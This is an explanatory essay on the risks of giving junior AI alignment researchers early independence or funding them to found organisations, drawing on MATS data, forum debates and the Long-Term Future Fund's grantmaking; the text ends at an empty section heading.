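# Early independence in AI alignment research: the risks of sending junior researchers out alone or to found organisations

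## What early independence means and why alignment research is short of leads

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers testing, misuse and governance. Many of the people now entering the field are early in their careers, meaning they have little or no experience leading research or managing staff, whatever their age. Far fewer people can serve as research leads, who choose the questions and direct other people's work on them.

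Funders and training programmes have responded partly by giving some junior people early independence, which means paying them to do research alone, run a small group or start an organisation without first spending years working under a lead. In most sciences, those years are spent on a doctorate and then in somebody else's laboratory, but alignment research has drifted away from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety work has moved into AI companies and into non-profits that have more money than university departments and can act faster.

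Critics worry that people who have never managed anyone will manage badly, and that their staff will suffer for it. They worry that a researcher with no colleagues will spend months on a mistake that a supervisor would have caught early. They also worry that the field will spread its few able people across so many research agendas that none has enough people to make progress. (An agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that can occupy a person or team for years.) Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started his own organisation, argued the other side in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), saying that a lot of talent is going unused and that existing organisations grow too slowly to absorb it.

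### Three forms of independence

These worries matter more for some kinds of independence than for others, because the kinds differ in who supervises the researcher, who checks the work and who can stop it.

An independent researcher lives on grants or savings and has no employer or supervisor. They can choose to have their work checked by posting drafts online, asking acquaintances for comments, or submitting a paper to a conference, but conference reviewers see the work long after the important choices have been made. In practice, the only outside check is often the funder's power to refuse a second grant, and a bad project can continue until the first one runs out. Some of these grants are small. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* carried a 2026 notice of a $1 million round for projects on existential risk from AI, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Others are much larger. The Alignment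 Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* mentions that recipients may also get computing resources and expert guidance. Guidance helps, but a grantee can ignore an adviser more freely than an employee can ignore a manager.

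A junior person can also lead a few colleagues inside an organisation that somebody else runs. The alignment organisation Resolution has a layer of such leads, though they need not be junior. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a fellow placed there would work with its founders and its "Research Program Leads", and would join an operations team that clears obstacles for the researchers. In this arrangement, the head of the host organisation supervises the lead, and colleagues who know the subject can read work in progress. The host can end a project, move its staff or replace the lead without closing an organisation. But the lead has to work on questions the host will tolerate, and the arrangement also uses some of the host's senior attention, which the field lacks.

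Founders have the most freedom and the most to manage. They answer to a board, if there is one, and often choose its first members themselves. Their employees are best placed to check the research day to day, but may find it hard to tell the boss that the agenda is wrong. A board can dismiss a founder and funders can let the money run out, but by then other people's jobs are at stake. Founding also involves much larger sums. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), opened a call for founders named Project Tailwind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* quotes its terms as up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Rishub Jain, a former Google researcher, and his co-founder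 had raised $6.5 million for a non-profit, Sampura Research, with another $4.2 million pledged. The report covers Sampura's plans and funding at its start, so it illustrates the scale of founding but is not yet evidence of how founding turns out.

Fellowships often come just before independence, but they are not independence in any of these senses. The MATS programme pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors and gives each fellow a dedicated research manager for the 12 weeks of its main phase. OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, provides mentoring from the company's staff, a cohort of peers and an optional desk in a shared Berkeley workspace. Each fellow must finish with a substantial output such as a paper or a dataset, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).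 Fellows in both programmes have someone following their work throughout, and the difficulty comes when the fellowship ends and that support stops.

### Why leads are scarce

The fullest recent account of the shortage comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS held in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and grantmaking organisations. They told him that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation may have the money to hire people but be unable to train them. It then looks for people, mostly senior already, who need hardly any training and can set an agenda, work without direction and contribute at once.

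The shortage of leads can sustain itself, though Teichman does not spell this out. Juniors who might have become leads after a few years under a good one don't get that experience, so the supply of leads stays low.

Mentors in the field seem to be thinly spread. According to MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 selection, a typical cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, or barely more than one fellow per mentor. This ratio isn't a fixed limit, because mentors have other jobs and a full-time manager could presumably take on more people. Still, it suggests why a few hundred extra juniors are a serious load for a field of this size.

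At some larger organisations in the interviews, the bottleneck was bureaucratic. They had the capacity to take people on but could not because of internal limits on headcount, which more senior researchers would not have removed.

Hiring mistakes are serious where supervision is scarce, so employers are picky about evidence. They give more weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to hearing from a colleague whose judgement they know, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Academic references count for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships matter so much because they let a mentor watch somebody work for weeks.

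But interviewees told MATS that three-month projects frequently fail to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. This is probably the interviews' most important finding for funders. "Independent" can describe a skill, choosing good problems and noticing one's own errors, or an arrangement, having no boss. A solo grant gives a new fellowship graduate the arrangement, but the funder is relying on a record that a mentor and a research manager helped to produce. Even an excellent record of this kind may reveal little about whether the graduate has the skill.

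The obvious remedy is to observe researchers for longer, which already happens to some extent. MATS reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in one cohort were going on to a six-month extension. Employers in the interviews also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering independence and "research taste", the knack of picking promising directions and scoping them sensibly. Some employers instead wanted a shorter, four-week work trial, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. Such a trial makes sense for judging whether somebody would fit into a particular team, but a funder would learn very little from it about how the same person would manage alone.

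What employers want also differs from what the field needs. MATS sorts researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage projects and support other people's research. Current demand is mostly for Iterators, yet Teichman suggests that training people who can set agendas may be worth more to the field. In a comment on his findings, he says that most organisations start with one Connector who has an agenda, and that everyone else iterates on it. Demand also varies with an organisation's size. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) summarised earlier interviews in which groups with fewer than 10 staff put Iterators first, while groups of 10 to 30 put Amplifiers first. A founder who hired well at the start can therefore reach about ten employees without anyone who knows how to manage.

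AI tools seem to be having the same effect. Interviewees reported that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, whereas juniors tend to accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they are right, there will be fewer jobs in which juniors can learn under supervision, just as judgement becomes more valuable.

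Teichman calls these findings a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 made each point. MATS chose the organisations, and it may have a stake in the findings because it trains researchers and ends its account with an appeal for donations. But a training programme has no obvious motive to report that employers find its three-month format too short, so that finding deserves more credit than most.

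### How many fellows, how many founders

It is clearer how many junior researchers are entering the field than how many leads it lacks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of roughly three years of writing on AI safety hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. It also reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS had about 120 places for about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026, enough for about 5% of them.

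Most of what is known about alumni's later careers concerns MATS. The review repeats two figures from the programme, that 80% of alumni went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. MATS words them more narrowly in the call for its ninth cohort. Both cover only people who graduated before 2025, and the 10% are those who co-founded start-ups that are still active. Alumni whose organisations have closed are not counted, so the share who ever tried founding must be at least 10% and may be a good deal higher. The figure therefore gives no failure rate. It also counts people, so three co-founders of one organisation count as three. MATS had trained about 450 researchers in total by the time of the call, so 10% of those who graduated before 2025 is fewer than 45 founders.

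The 80% figure also needs care because MATS is prestigious, and other programmes may place their people less well. The reviewer cites a tally by Chris Clay across several fellowships that is also near 80%, but Clay doubts its reliability. Alumni surveys also overstate programmes' success. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 people chose to answer a MATS alumni survey, and the MATS analysis warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented.

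Researchers can also stay in the field without finding a supervisor. In December 2024, MATS found that 33% of the scholars who had finished its spring 2024 extension were doing independent research, while only 6% were working at technical safety organisations. Another 22% were pursuing doctorates, and 17% had not found employment. One had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. This was a single cohort, early in its members' careers, and some of them surely preferred to work alone. Even so, the gap between the numbers in independent research and at safety organisations is roughly what we would expect if employers hire only people who need no supervision.

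The 2026 review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information. No incubator (a programme that helps people form organisations) appeared to have published anything about a shortage of promising founders. The reviewer guesses that a few tens of organisations start each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. The reviewer still leans towards thinking that the field could use more founders, but allows that there may already be enough of them and too little infrastructure to support them.

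The reviewer who made this admission had been in the field for four months and concedes that much of the review rests on material from MATS, so the review cannot independently confirm the 2025 interviews. It does give a reason to treat the shortage of research leads separately from any shortage of founders. Incubators and funders look for credibility, which people mostly earn through research, but the reviewer argues that a great researcher is quite unlikely to be a great leader as well. Research managers can also be very good without having been outstanding researchers. A shortage of leaders can be hard to see from outside, because when a director leaves and no successor is found, a researcher may fill the post out of duty.

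## The 2023 and 2025 proposals for more organisations, and the objections

Marius Hobbhahn published *There should be more AI safety orgs* in September 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, and warned readers that, as a new founder, he obviously believed there was a gap to fill. He opened by conceding that under most normal circumstances it is probably unreasonable to start an organisation and much smarter to join an existing one, find a mentor there and help it grow from within. His case for new organisations therefore depends on AI safety in 2023 being an exception. He also advised people who already had jobs in the field to stay where they were in nearly all cases.

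### Hobbhahn's case

Apollo was hiring when he wrote, and many more candidates met a reasonable bar than it could employ. He thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations, and he expected better-established employers to be rejecting even stronger people. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure is for people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the higher one is for people who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring.

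He admitted that he had no solid method for this, and the guess may well be too high. Someone who applies to six organisations and joins the last one has been rejected by five, so anyone estimating from several employers' rejections will count some people more than once. The upper figure also assumes mentoring that the field is short of. Still, employers were clearly turning good people away. One commenter under the post had led a team in industry, then spent about a year and a half working alone on alignment and applying to many organisations, all of which rejected them. They were sick of having no colleagues. They later edited the comment to add that they had found a good position through the post.

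Hobbhahn did not think grants for independent research could absorb these people. He argued that hardly anyone with a family or an established career will take the risk, and that most people enjoy work more and get more done in a team.

Hobbhahn also argued that existing organisations could not grow fast enough, though he called this part of the argument speculative. He estimated that the field had 100 to 500 full-time staff, and compared this with the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 who worked on the Apollo programme. An effort on that scale would need roughly a thousand times as many people. If transformative AI came around 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years to reach that scale in time. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or sooner and wanted much of the growth to come early, so he preferred tenfold growth every two years. He thought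 a handful of existing organisations could grow tenfold in about four years, but that growing tenfold in two would probably require new organisations.

Headcounts from two giant engineering programmes are a poor guide to how many researchers alignment needs. The more useful claim is that established groups cannot keep tripling every year, as they would have to do to grow tenfold in two years. A commenter who had once favoured expanding existing organisations came to agree with the proposal after talking to people inside them, who found that larger groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction. But new organisations have to hire and train people too. When a group of 100 and a group of 5 both grow by half, the larger one adds 50 jobs and the smaller one adds two or three.

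Hobbhahn then argued that the opportunity cost of funding new organisations would plausibly be minimal even if more than half of them failed. Many of the people they employed would otherwise contribute nothing to safety, he wrote, and some might join teams that make AI more capable. When an organisation folded, its staff could apply elsewhere with the skills they had gained. He had heard the worry that new groups would keep talented people from leading AI companies that could use them better, but he found it weak because those companies have more money, status, computing power and mentorship and could probably hire away anyone they wanted.

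That reply covers people who are stuck in a start-up, but not people who choose to stay in one when they would achieve more elsewhere. The argument also mostly leaves out money. A grant that supports five people for a year could have paid for something else. Somebody also has to evaluate the grant, and Open Philanthropy's programme officer, replying under the post, described evaluation as a serious constraint.

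Some of the people Hobbhahn had talked to said that the field lacked good agendas and research leads, not organisations. He granted that this was technically true but asked where leads were supposed to come from, since people who had learned under good mentors mostly went to the big companies and rarely founded anything. He thought that many people he knew could run an agenda for 3 to 10 people despite having no experience of research leadership, though they would make many mistakes early on and grow into the role. They would not need a great agenda at first, because they could spend a year or so replicating other people's results, extending existing work or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over, and their own ideas would follow. He gave much the same answer about mentors, pointing out that they had all been junior once.

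His evidence that people can learn to lead this way is his opinion of people he knows, including the juniors behind two agendas he said he would fund. The plan for the first year is more cautious than it sounds, because a team replicating published work can check its results against known ones. Its members could do the same work under a lead in an existing organisation, if one would take them. Another commenter proposed a similar arrangement, in which new groups would sit inside established ones and answer fully to their leadership. The commenter's reason was that each independent group is one more place where dangerous information can leak or somebody can advance AI capabilities by accident. People would still learn by doing, but supervising them would take up senior people's time, as it usually does.

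Hobbhahn suggested a standard "starter package" for new groups of up to five people, with $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. It would cover salaries, computing, office space and equipment, so a full team at the top rate would cost $1.5 million. He also gives a smaller version of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. This fits his advice that two to five people should try working together for half a year and disband without hard feelings if it goes badly. The smaller version commits a funder for half as long. However, a group that spends those six months replicating known results will have shown that it can work together and do competent experiments, but not that it can choose a good problem. Employers told MATS that they could not judge this skill from a three-month project.

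### Kidd's case

Ryan Kidd made a broader argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, according to *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Stories podcast episode about his career. He declared an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and called the post a set of hot takes with less support than he would like. He credited ChatGPT as co-author.

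Kidd wrote mainly about status, whereas Hobbhahn wrote about a shortage of jobs. Researchers in AI safety often get more prestige, more pay and better access to offices and advisers than people who build organisations, so ambitious people become researchers. He also thinks the people most alert to catastrophic risk tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, unlike most people who start companies. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, and he believes this discourages others from starting their own. He wanted podcasts and career advisers to encourage people to found organisations, funders to explicitly invite proposals for new ones, and shared offices to introduce would-be founders to advisers and donors.

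Kidd's main figures come from MATS. Applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers put to work was growing only 1.25-fold. (In a copy of the post from mid-November 2025, the figure for mentors was 1.5-fold.) Kidd wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Growth of 1.25-fold a year would make it about six times larger, which is more than half the lower target. The upper target would need growth of almost 1.8-fold a year. So the case for many new founders depends heavily on which end of that range the field needs, and Kidd gives no argument for either.

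Kidd's proposal also covers a wider group of founders than Hobbhahn's, including people who start training programmes, advocacy groups and companies with a product to sell, as well as research organisations.

### What a founder has to understand

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, was the most persistent critic in the long discussion of Kidd's post. He agreed that many more people should found organisations but thought Kidd's arguments were quite weak. In his experience, the best organisations had founders who also wrote a lot and worked out their own picture of the problem while running them, although he admitted that even this was not a great predictor. He wanted prospective founders to publish their thinking, or at least to spend a substantial period with a mentor who had done so.

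Another critic, whom other commenters call Neel, is evidently Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to his 80,000 Hours interview. Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internals to work out how it computes its answers. Nanda generally recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation, because a founder must constantly judge what is best, has no real mentor to defer to and often gets no clear feedback when a judgement is wrong. He thought these problems applied even to a group that takes over an existing agenda, and he expected most attempts to found interpretability organisations to fail. He struggled to think of one that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. He was excited about having more good founders but did not think advertising the path loudly to junior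 people would produce them.

Kidd replied that Nanda himself had few papers and little mentoring experience when Kidd first asked him to be a MATS mentor, and had since become one of the field's most influential mentors and researchers. Kidd concluded that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. Nanda's example shows that a junior person can grow into a senior role quickly, but a mentor at MATS works inside a programme that other people run. Nanda became a team leader in a similar way when, as he told 80,000 Hours, he took over from a lead who stepped down a few months after he joined. In both cases he learned by doing within an organisation that could have replaced him, which is closer to Hobbhahn's opening concession than to Hobbhahn's proposal.

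Kidd qualified his proposal considerably when questioned. He agreed that strong researchers should found research start-ups, said that he had not mainly been addressing junior people, and suggested pairing someone good at operations with someone technically strong. He still claimed that field-building, advocacy and product work do not require research skill and that people might learn them on the job. A commenter objected that nobody should build a field they do not understand. Kidd replied that the best field-building organisations probably did have founders with experience of such work, but that the bar might be surprisingly low. His post therefore offers much less encouragement than its title suggests to junior people who want to start alignment research groups, and the main argument in their favour is still Hobbhahn's.

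### Feedback without a market

An ordinary start-up with a poor product eventually runs out of customers, but a commenter under Kidd's post pointed out that a safety non-profit takes its cues from funders, the big AI companies and what people in the Bay Area find prestigious. The commenter argued that the companies largely shape that prestige, and that only Open Philanthropy could pay for growth on the scale Kidd wanted. Founders who mainly want to build something large would therefore drift towards work that these few institutions already like. The commenter had more hope for reluctant founders, who build a team because they see work that needs doing and cannot do it all themselves.

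Habryka made the related point that safety organisations don't have market forces to help them, so they depend far more on their leaders' own understanding. He has been pessimistic about philanthropy in general, calling it "one of the most cursed games in existence" in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

Kidd liked the comment about prestige and described how MATS guards against the danger. MATS picks some mentors for the diversity of their views, and its selection committee includes people who disagree with each other and must declare conflicts of interest. He expected the problem to shrink as the field grew and became more varied. These precautions are sensible for a large programme, but a new group of five with a single funder has no such committee.

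Venture capital could provide something like a market, and both Kidd and Hobbhahn recommended that some founders seek it. But investors reward what sells, and one commenter warned that founders would invent ideas that sound good but are useless for safety. Kidd said he liked some of the for-profit safety start-ups he had seen and disliked others.

Without a market, an organisation's survival is also weaker evidence of its value. A company that has lasted three years has usually found paying customers, but a non-profit may have persuaded only its original funder. Counting the safety organisations that last will therefore overstate how many were worth founding.

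### Rejected applicants and falling standards

Kidd said he did not really understand the fear that fast growth would dilute the field. If outreach attracted many weaker people, he argued, grantmakers and training programmes could keep their standards high. Habryka replied that some of the people they turned away would feel that the field owed them resources, press for easier entry and learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, so that those signals would no longer distinguish good candidates. He compared this with the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, a Lightcone memo he had edited for publication the same week, he recommended turning people down early to preserve trust and integrity within a group.

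Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years without feeling much pressure from rejected applicants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Habryka answered that his theory predicts more applicants per place, so a falling acceptance rate is not evidence against it. He is right, because the rate depends on how many people apply, and a programme can accept a smaller share of applicants while getting worse at choosing among them.

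Habryka and Kidd also disagreed about the quality of the fellows. Habryka thought that the quality of the median fellow had declined for several cohorts and that half of recent fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd denied this and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The fourth had more people who impressed them, but also more who were very incompetent. Most fellows in the eighth seemed very concerned about existential risk, though some had apparently never thought about it. These are one participant's impressions, but they are consistent with MATS having become better at finding engineers but not at finding people who think hard about which problems matter, an ability that future founders need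 more than future employees do.

The same numbers give Hobbhahn some support. A programme that rejects 96% of applicants must be turning away some who would have got in when it accepted a third. But new organisations for these applicants would need someone to select them. As another commenter told Kidd, selection takes money and skilled people's time, and harsher filters reject more good candidates by mistake.

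### Harm to others

A commenter whom Kidd addresses as Cleo argued that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors like founders who take risks because an investor can lose only the stake, while the gains have no limit, so a portfolio of risky bets can pay off even if most of them fail. This reasoning does not apply to AI safety, where a bad organisation can do damage well beyond the money spent on it. Cleo also cited the unilateralist's curse. When many groups decide separately whether to do something dangerous, the group that most underestimates the danger may go ahead, and every additional group makes this more likely.

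Kidd thought it relatively hard for a safety start-up to do significant harm, because so much of the economy is already advancing AI capabilities that one small group adds little. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and a toxic advocacy organisation. Hobbhahn had reasoned similarly in 2023, when he estimated that a group with less than about $50 million probably could not train a model near the frontier. He still wanted funders to check that a group's leaders cared about safety for the right reasons and that its agenda would not advance capabilities much.

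Small groups can also do harm in other ways. Habryka suspected that young people urged to start something in AI safety would by default end up building reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which companies train their models, and selling them to the big AI companies. He guessed that this would make matters worse, but was not confident. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Another commenter thought these environments were on balance good for safety, because real misalignment is easier to spot when a model behaves well in ordinary work.

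Counting organisations gives each one the same weight, which is misleading when a few are enormous. For Habryka, the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Kidd named a different group, including Redwood Research, METR and MATS. Hobbhahn had listed OpenAI among the bets that had not turned out as funders hoped, since it took a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and became one of the biggest developers of advanced AI. Although OpenAI was not a small group of juniors, it shows that an organisation can do more harm by succeeding than by folding, a possibility that Hobbhahn's reassurance about failed start-ups does not address.

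Recruitment can also backfire. A commenter who had helped with workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, recalled that their most obvious effect was on a participant who arrived without much interest in AI safety, left intending to work on it, and a few months later took a job advancing capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading companies.

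### A break-even calculation

Some made-up numbers help to show which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose a team is worth S if its organisation lasts and F if it folds. Its members would together have produced A if they had stayed elsewhere, and the organisation does an expected harm h to others. If p is the chance that it lasts, founding is worth pS + (1 − p)F − h. It beats the alternative when that sum is greater than A, which is to say when

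p > (A + h − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a lasting team is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 1, for the experience it leaves behind. The table shows how likely a team must be to last for founding it to be worthwhile.

| Value of the members' work elsewhere (A) | Chance needed if h = 0.5 | Chance needed if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: founding always pays | 11% |
| 1 | 6% | 22% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% |
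| 5 | 50% | 67% |

Hobbhahn's argument belongs in the top row. If the members would otherwise contribute nothing and the harm is small, even a team that is certain to fail is worth funding, because the experience is worth more than the harm. His argument doesn't require most new organisations to survive, and he allowed for more than half of them failing. If 40% last and h is 0.5, founding is worthwhile as long as the members' other work would have been worth less than 4.1. If h is 2, the limit drops to 2.6.

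Each extra point of A or h raises the required chance by 11 percentage points in every row, so a critic can accept Hobbhahn's view of how often organisations fail and still reject his conclusion. Habryka came close to making this argument about A. He told Kidd that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR AI, which could absorb a great deal of talent, whereas Hobbhahn had assumed the opposite. But Habryka also thought that joining many of these employers would have quite bad consequences, which could make A zero or negative and so favour founding. Kidd did not believe that a great founder would expand the field more by joining one of those organisations than by starting a new one.

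A is unlikely to be the same for everyone in a team. If an established group would have hired one member, whose work there would be worth 3, and nobody would have hired the other four, the team's A is 3 and the threshold is 28%. The member with the offer is probably the one the others want as leader. Another commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that founders are undervalued because, without them, the organisation and all its jobs might not exist. That is a fair reason to credit a founder with S, but the calculation must then subtract what everyone in those jobs would have done instead.

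A and p also tend to rise together. A person several employers want has a high A and a better chance of building something that lasts. Someone every employer has rejected has an A near zero, but the employers may have had good reason, commonly that the applicant needs supervision. Hobbhahn's case is strongest for people rejected only because employers had no room, and a funder cannot easily tell them from other rejected applicants.

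The calculation subtracts the same amount for harm whether or not the organisation lasts. The result changes sharply if the harm comes mainly from organisations that last. Suppose that one lasting organisation in twenty does harm worth 100, while the other nineteen are worth 10 each. A lasting organisation is then worth 4.5 on average. With A at 3 and no other harm, the required chance of survival rises from 22% to 57%.

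A low S has a similar effect, and the size of S is also in dispute. Kidd named seven organisations that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch as reasons for optimism. Habryka was excited about two of them, quite negative about one and neutral or confused about the others. If half of the organisations that last are worth 10 and half are worth 2, the average S is 6, and the threshold at A = 3 and h = 0.5 rises from 28% to 50%.

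In the row with a 6% threshold, almost any plausible survival rate is high enough. In the rows with thresholds of 28% and 50%, a funder needs to know the actual rate, which MATS's figure for alumni founders does not provide.

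## The Long-Term Future Fund and researchers working alone

The Long-Term Future Fund has probably paid more independent alignment researchers than any other funder, so it is the natural place to start looking for a success rate for people working alone rather than in teams. It began in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety, as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, reports that the fund has since made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each. Some of the money went to organisations, and some to work on pandemics or nuclear war, but the fund came to specialise in small grants to individuals.

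### Whom the fund paid, and why

By early 2019 the managers were already funding people to work on their own. In that year's first round they backed three people doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify basic concepts such as what it would mean for an AI system to explore safely. The manager who recommended all three explained briefly that their research directions looked promising and that talking to them had taught the manager a lot about AI safety. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were to judge the quality of the work. The manager had co-founded a software company with one of the three, and disclosed this in the published reasons.

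The managers later explained their decisions more fully in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), which discusses many of the 27 grants they had made since the previous November, worth $1.65 million in total. One was $35,000 for John Wentworth to develop tools for testing his natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will tend to use much the same concepts as people do. Wentworth worked independently but had published many articles, and four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, would have supported him even without liking the project, because he thought researchers with a good record should have something like tenure. In September 2022 the fund gave Wentworth another $180,000 for a year's research. He had also begun to supervise MATS fellows, with great results according to *Some advice on independent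 research*, a post Marius Hobbhahn wrote before founding Apollo.

Adam Shimi had a much shorter record in alignment. He had finished a doctorate in distributed computing in 2020 and received $60,000 for a year of independent research to help him change fields. Adam Gleave, the manager responsible, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception because Shimi had learned to work with little oversight during his doctorate, was being mentored by Hubinger for about an hour a week, and wanted a job at an organisation but had struggled to find one during the pandemic.

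A grant meant to support a researcher while they look for a role can lead to prolonged independent work. In 2019 the fund paid Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, to study AI forecasting and strategy. Oliver Habryka had read only a little of her work and mainly wanted to give her time to find a suitable role. He warned that he would examine her output much more closely if she asked for more money to work alone. In 2021 she received $80,401, her third grant for independent research. Daniel Eth, who evaluated it, read her work, including a comparison of primate and bird brains. He thought her questions were ambitious and neglected and her methods mostly sound, though both of her main projects relied on very few data points. But he was somewhat sceptical that working independently was the best option for her.

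Joseph Bloom's 2023 application came closest to fitting Hobbhahn's argument about unplaced talent. Bloom wanted $50,000 for six months to study the computations inside a type of neural network that chooses actions. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, encouraged him to apply for jobs at safety organisations instead, because he thought people generally get more done there. But Larsen knew that competition might keep Bloom from getting any of those jobs, and in that case he thought the grant would be a great use of money. Bloom went on to raise more funding, and Anthropic mentioned him in a research update a few months later.

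These four are not typical. The managers singled them out for long explanations, and Wentworth is well known because his work succeeded. Each already had a doctorate, a research job, a body of articles or, in Bloom's case, some early results and a top-three place in a training course. Many of the fund's other listed grants went to people at an earlier stage who wanted time to study. One person received $8,333 in 2022 for two months of independent study to start a career as an alignment researcher, and another got $96,000 for a year of learning technical skills.

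The managers often set stipends at about 70% of what they thought the person could earn in industry. One of Habryka's reasons for the discount was to deter people who wanted a grant because they would be unsupervised and could get by without much visible progress. The discount may replace a little of a supervisor's role by discouraging people who plan to coast, but it doesn't help an honest researcher who is stuck.

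### Part-time managers and 263 grants

The fund grew quickly. In 2020 it funded 34 of 211 applications, for about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878, for about $9.1 million. These figures come from Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), which she wrote as she prepared to step down after more than two years as chair. The share of applications funded rose from 16% to 30%. Bergal had no particular reason to think the grants had got worse, but the managers later found that the stricter standard they adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

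She had pushed for one of the main causes of the growth herself, which was letting people apply at any time. Until 2021 they could apply only in three rounds a year. She thought the change brought in good projects that no other funder would have seen. But managers with other jobs could no longer plan around a few busy weeks and had to track separate deadlines all year. The median reply took 29 days, and some people waited far longer. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, collapsed. This sent more applicants to the fund just as money became scarce and each decision became harder.

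Most managers worked for the fund between 3 and 10 hours a week. In mid-2023 there were nine of them, including temporary guests. At the previous year's rate of about 17 applications a week, nine people working those hours would have had between one and a half and five hours for each application, if they spent no time on grants they had already made. If just 100 of the fund's grantees were researchers who needed an hour of supervision a week, supervising them would take 100 hours a week. Nine managers working ten hours each could supply only 90, even if they stopped reading applications.

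The managers also had little authority over a grantee beyond refusing a second grant. In 2020 they told applicants that they did not expect to renew most grants, since many were for a career change or a single project, and that they set a higher bar for second grants than for first ones. Where they could, they relied on someone else to supervise, as with Hubinger and Shimi. This draws on the same limited supply of mentors as the rest of the field.

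Rejected applicants often never learned why they were turned down. The managers received so many requests for feedback that they began to offer it only when one of them was actively interested in giving it. Someone suggested mentoring these applicants, arguing that people who want to run their own projects should need less direction than employees. A manager replied that employees of safety organisations are often just as self-directed, and that mentorship had made a big difference to some people in both groups. Getting a decision could also be difficult. In 2023 the fund put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications it thought worth funding, without telling all the applicants affected. One applicant emailed twice in four months before getting an answer.

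Bergal's main lesson was that a fund of this size runs poorly when its people work part-time with no real manager. The discussions she remembered from the early days had mostly stopped, and she called the fund a "solitary grantmaking machine". She considered hiring a full-time chair, going back to rounds, or giving each fund manager a separate budget. Like the field it supported, the fund was short of experienced people, and hiring less experienced fund managers had not helped. They sometimes missed considerations that made a grant much better or worse, and since she could not tell when this had happened, she felt she had to read the full applications herself.

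A former manager, commenting under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that managers with little time and guidance relied on their personal networks and other people's impressions. They found it easy to fund effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community, and were much less likely to notice promising strangers. New organisations with large budgets took especially long to assess, so managers were also more likely to fund individuals. If that is right, some of the money went to lone researchers because they were quicker to assess, which is no reason to think that working alone suits the research.

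Relying on recommendations from mutual friends could be harmful when fund managers cannot supervise the researchers they fund, because they then depend on choosing well. Such a recommendation is decent evidence that somebody is clever and sincere, but weaker evidence that they can work alone for six months without going wrong.

### How isolation damages research
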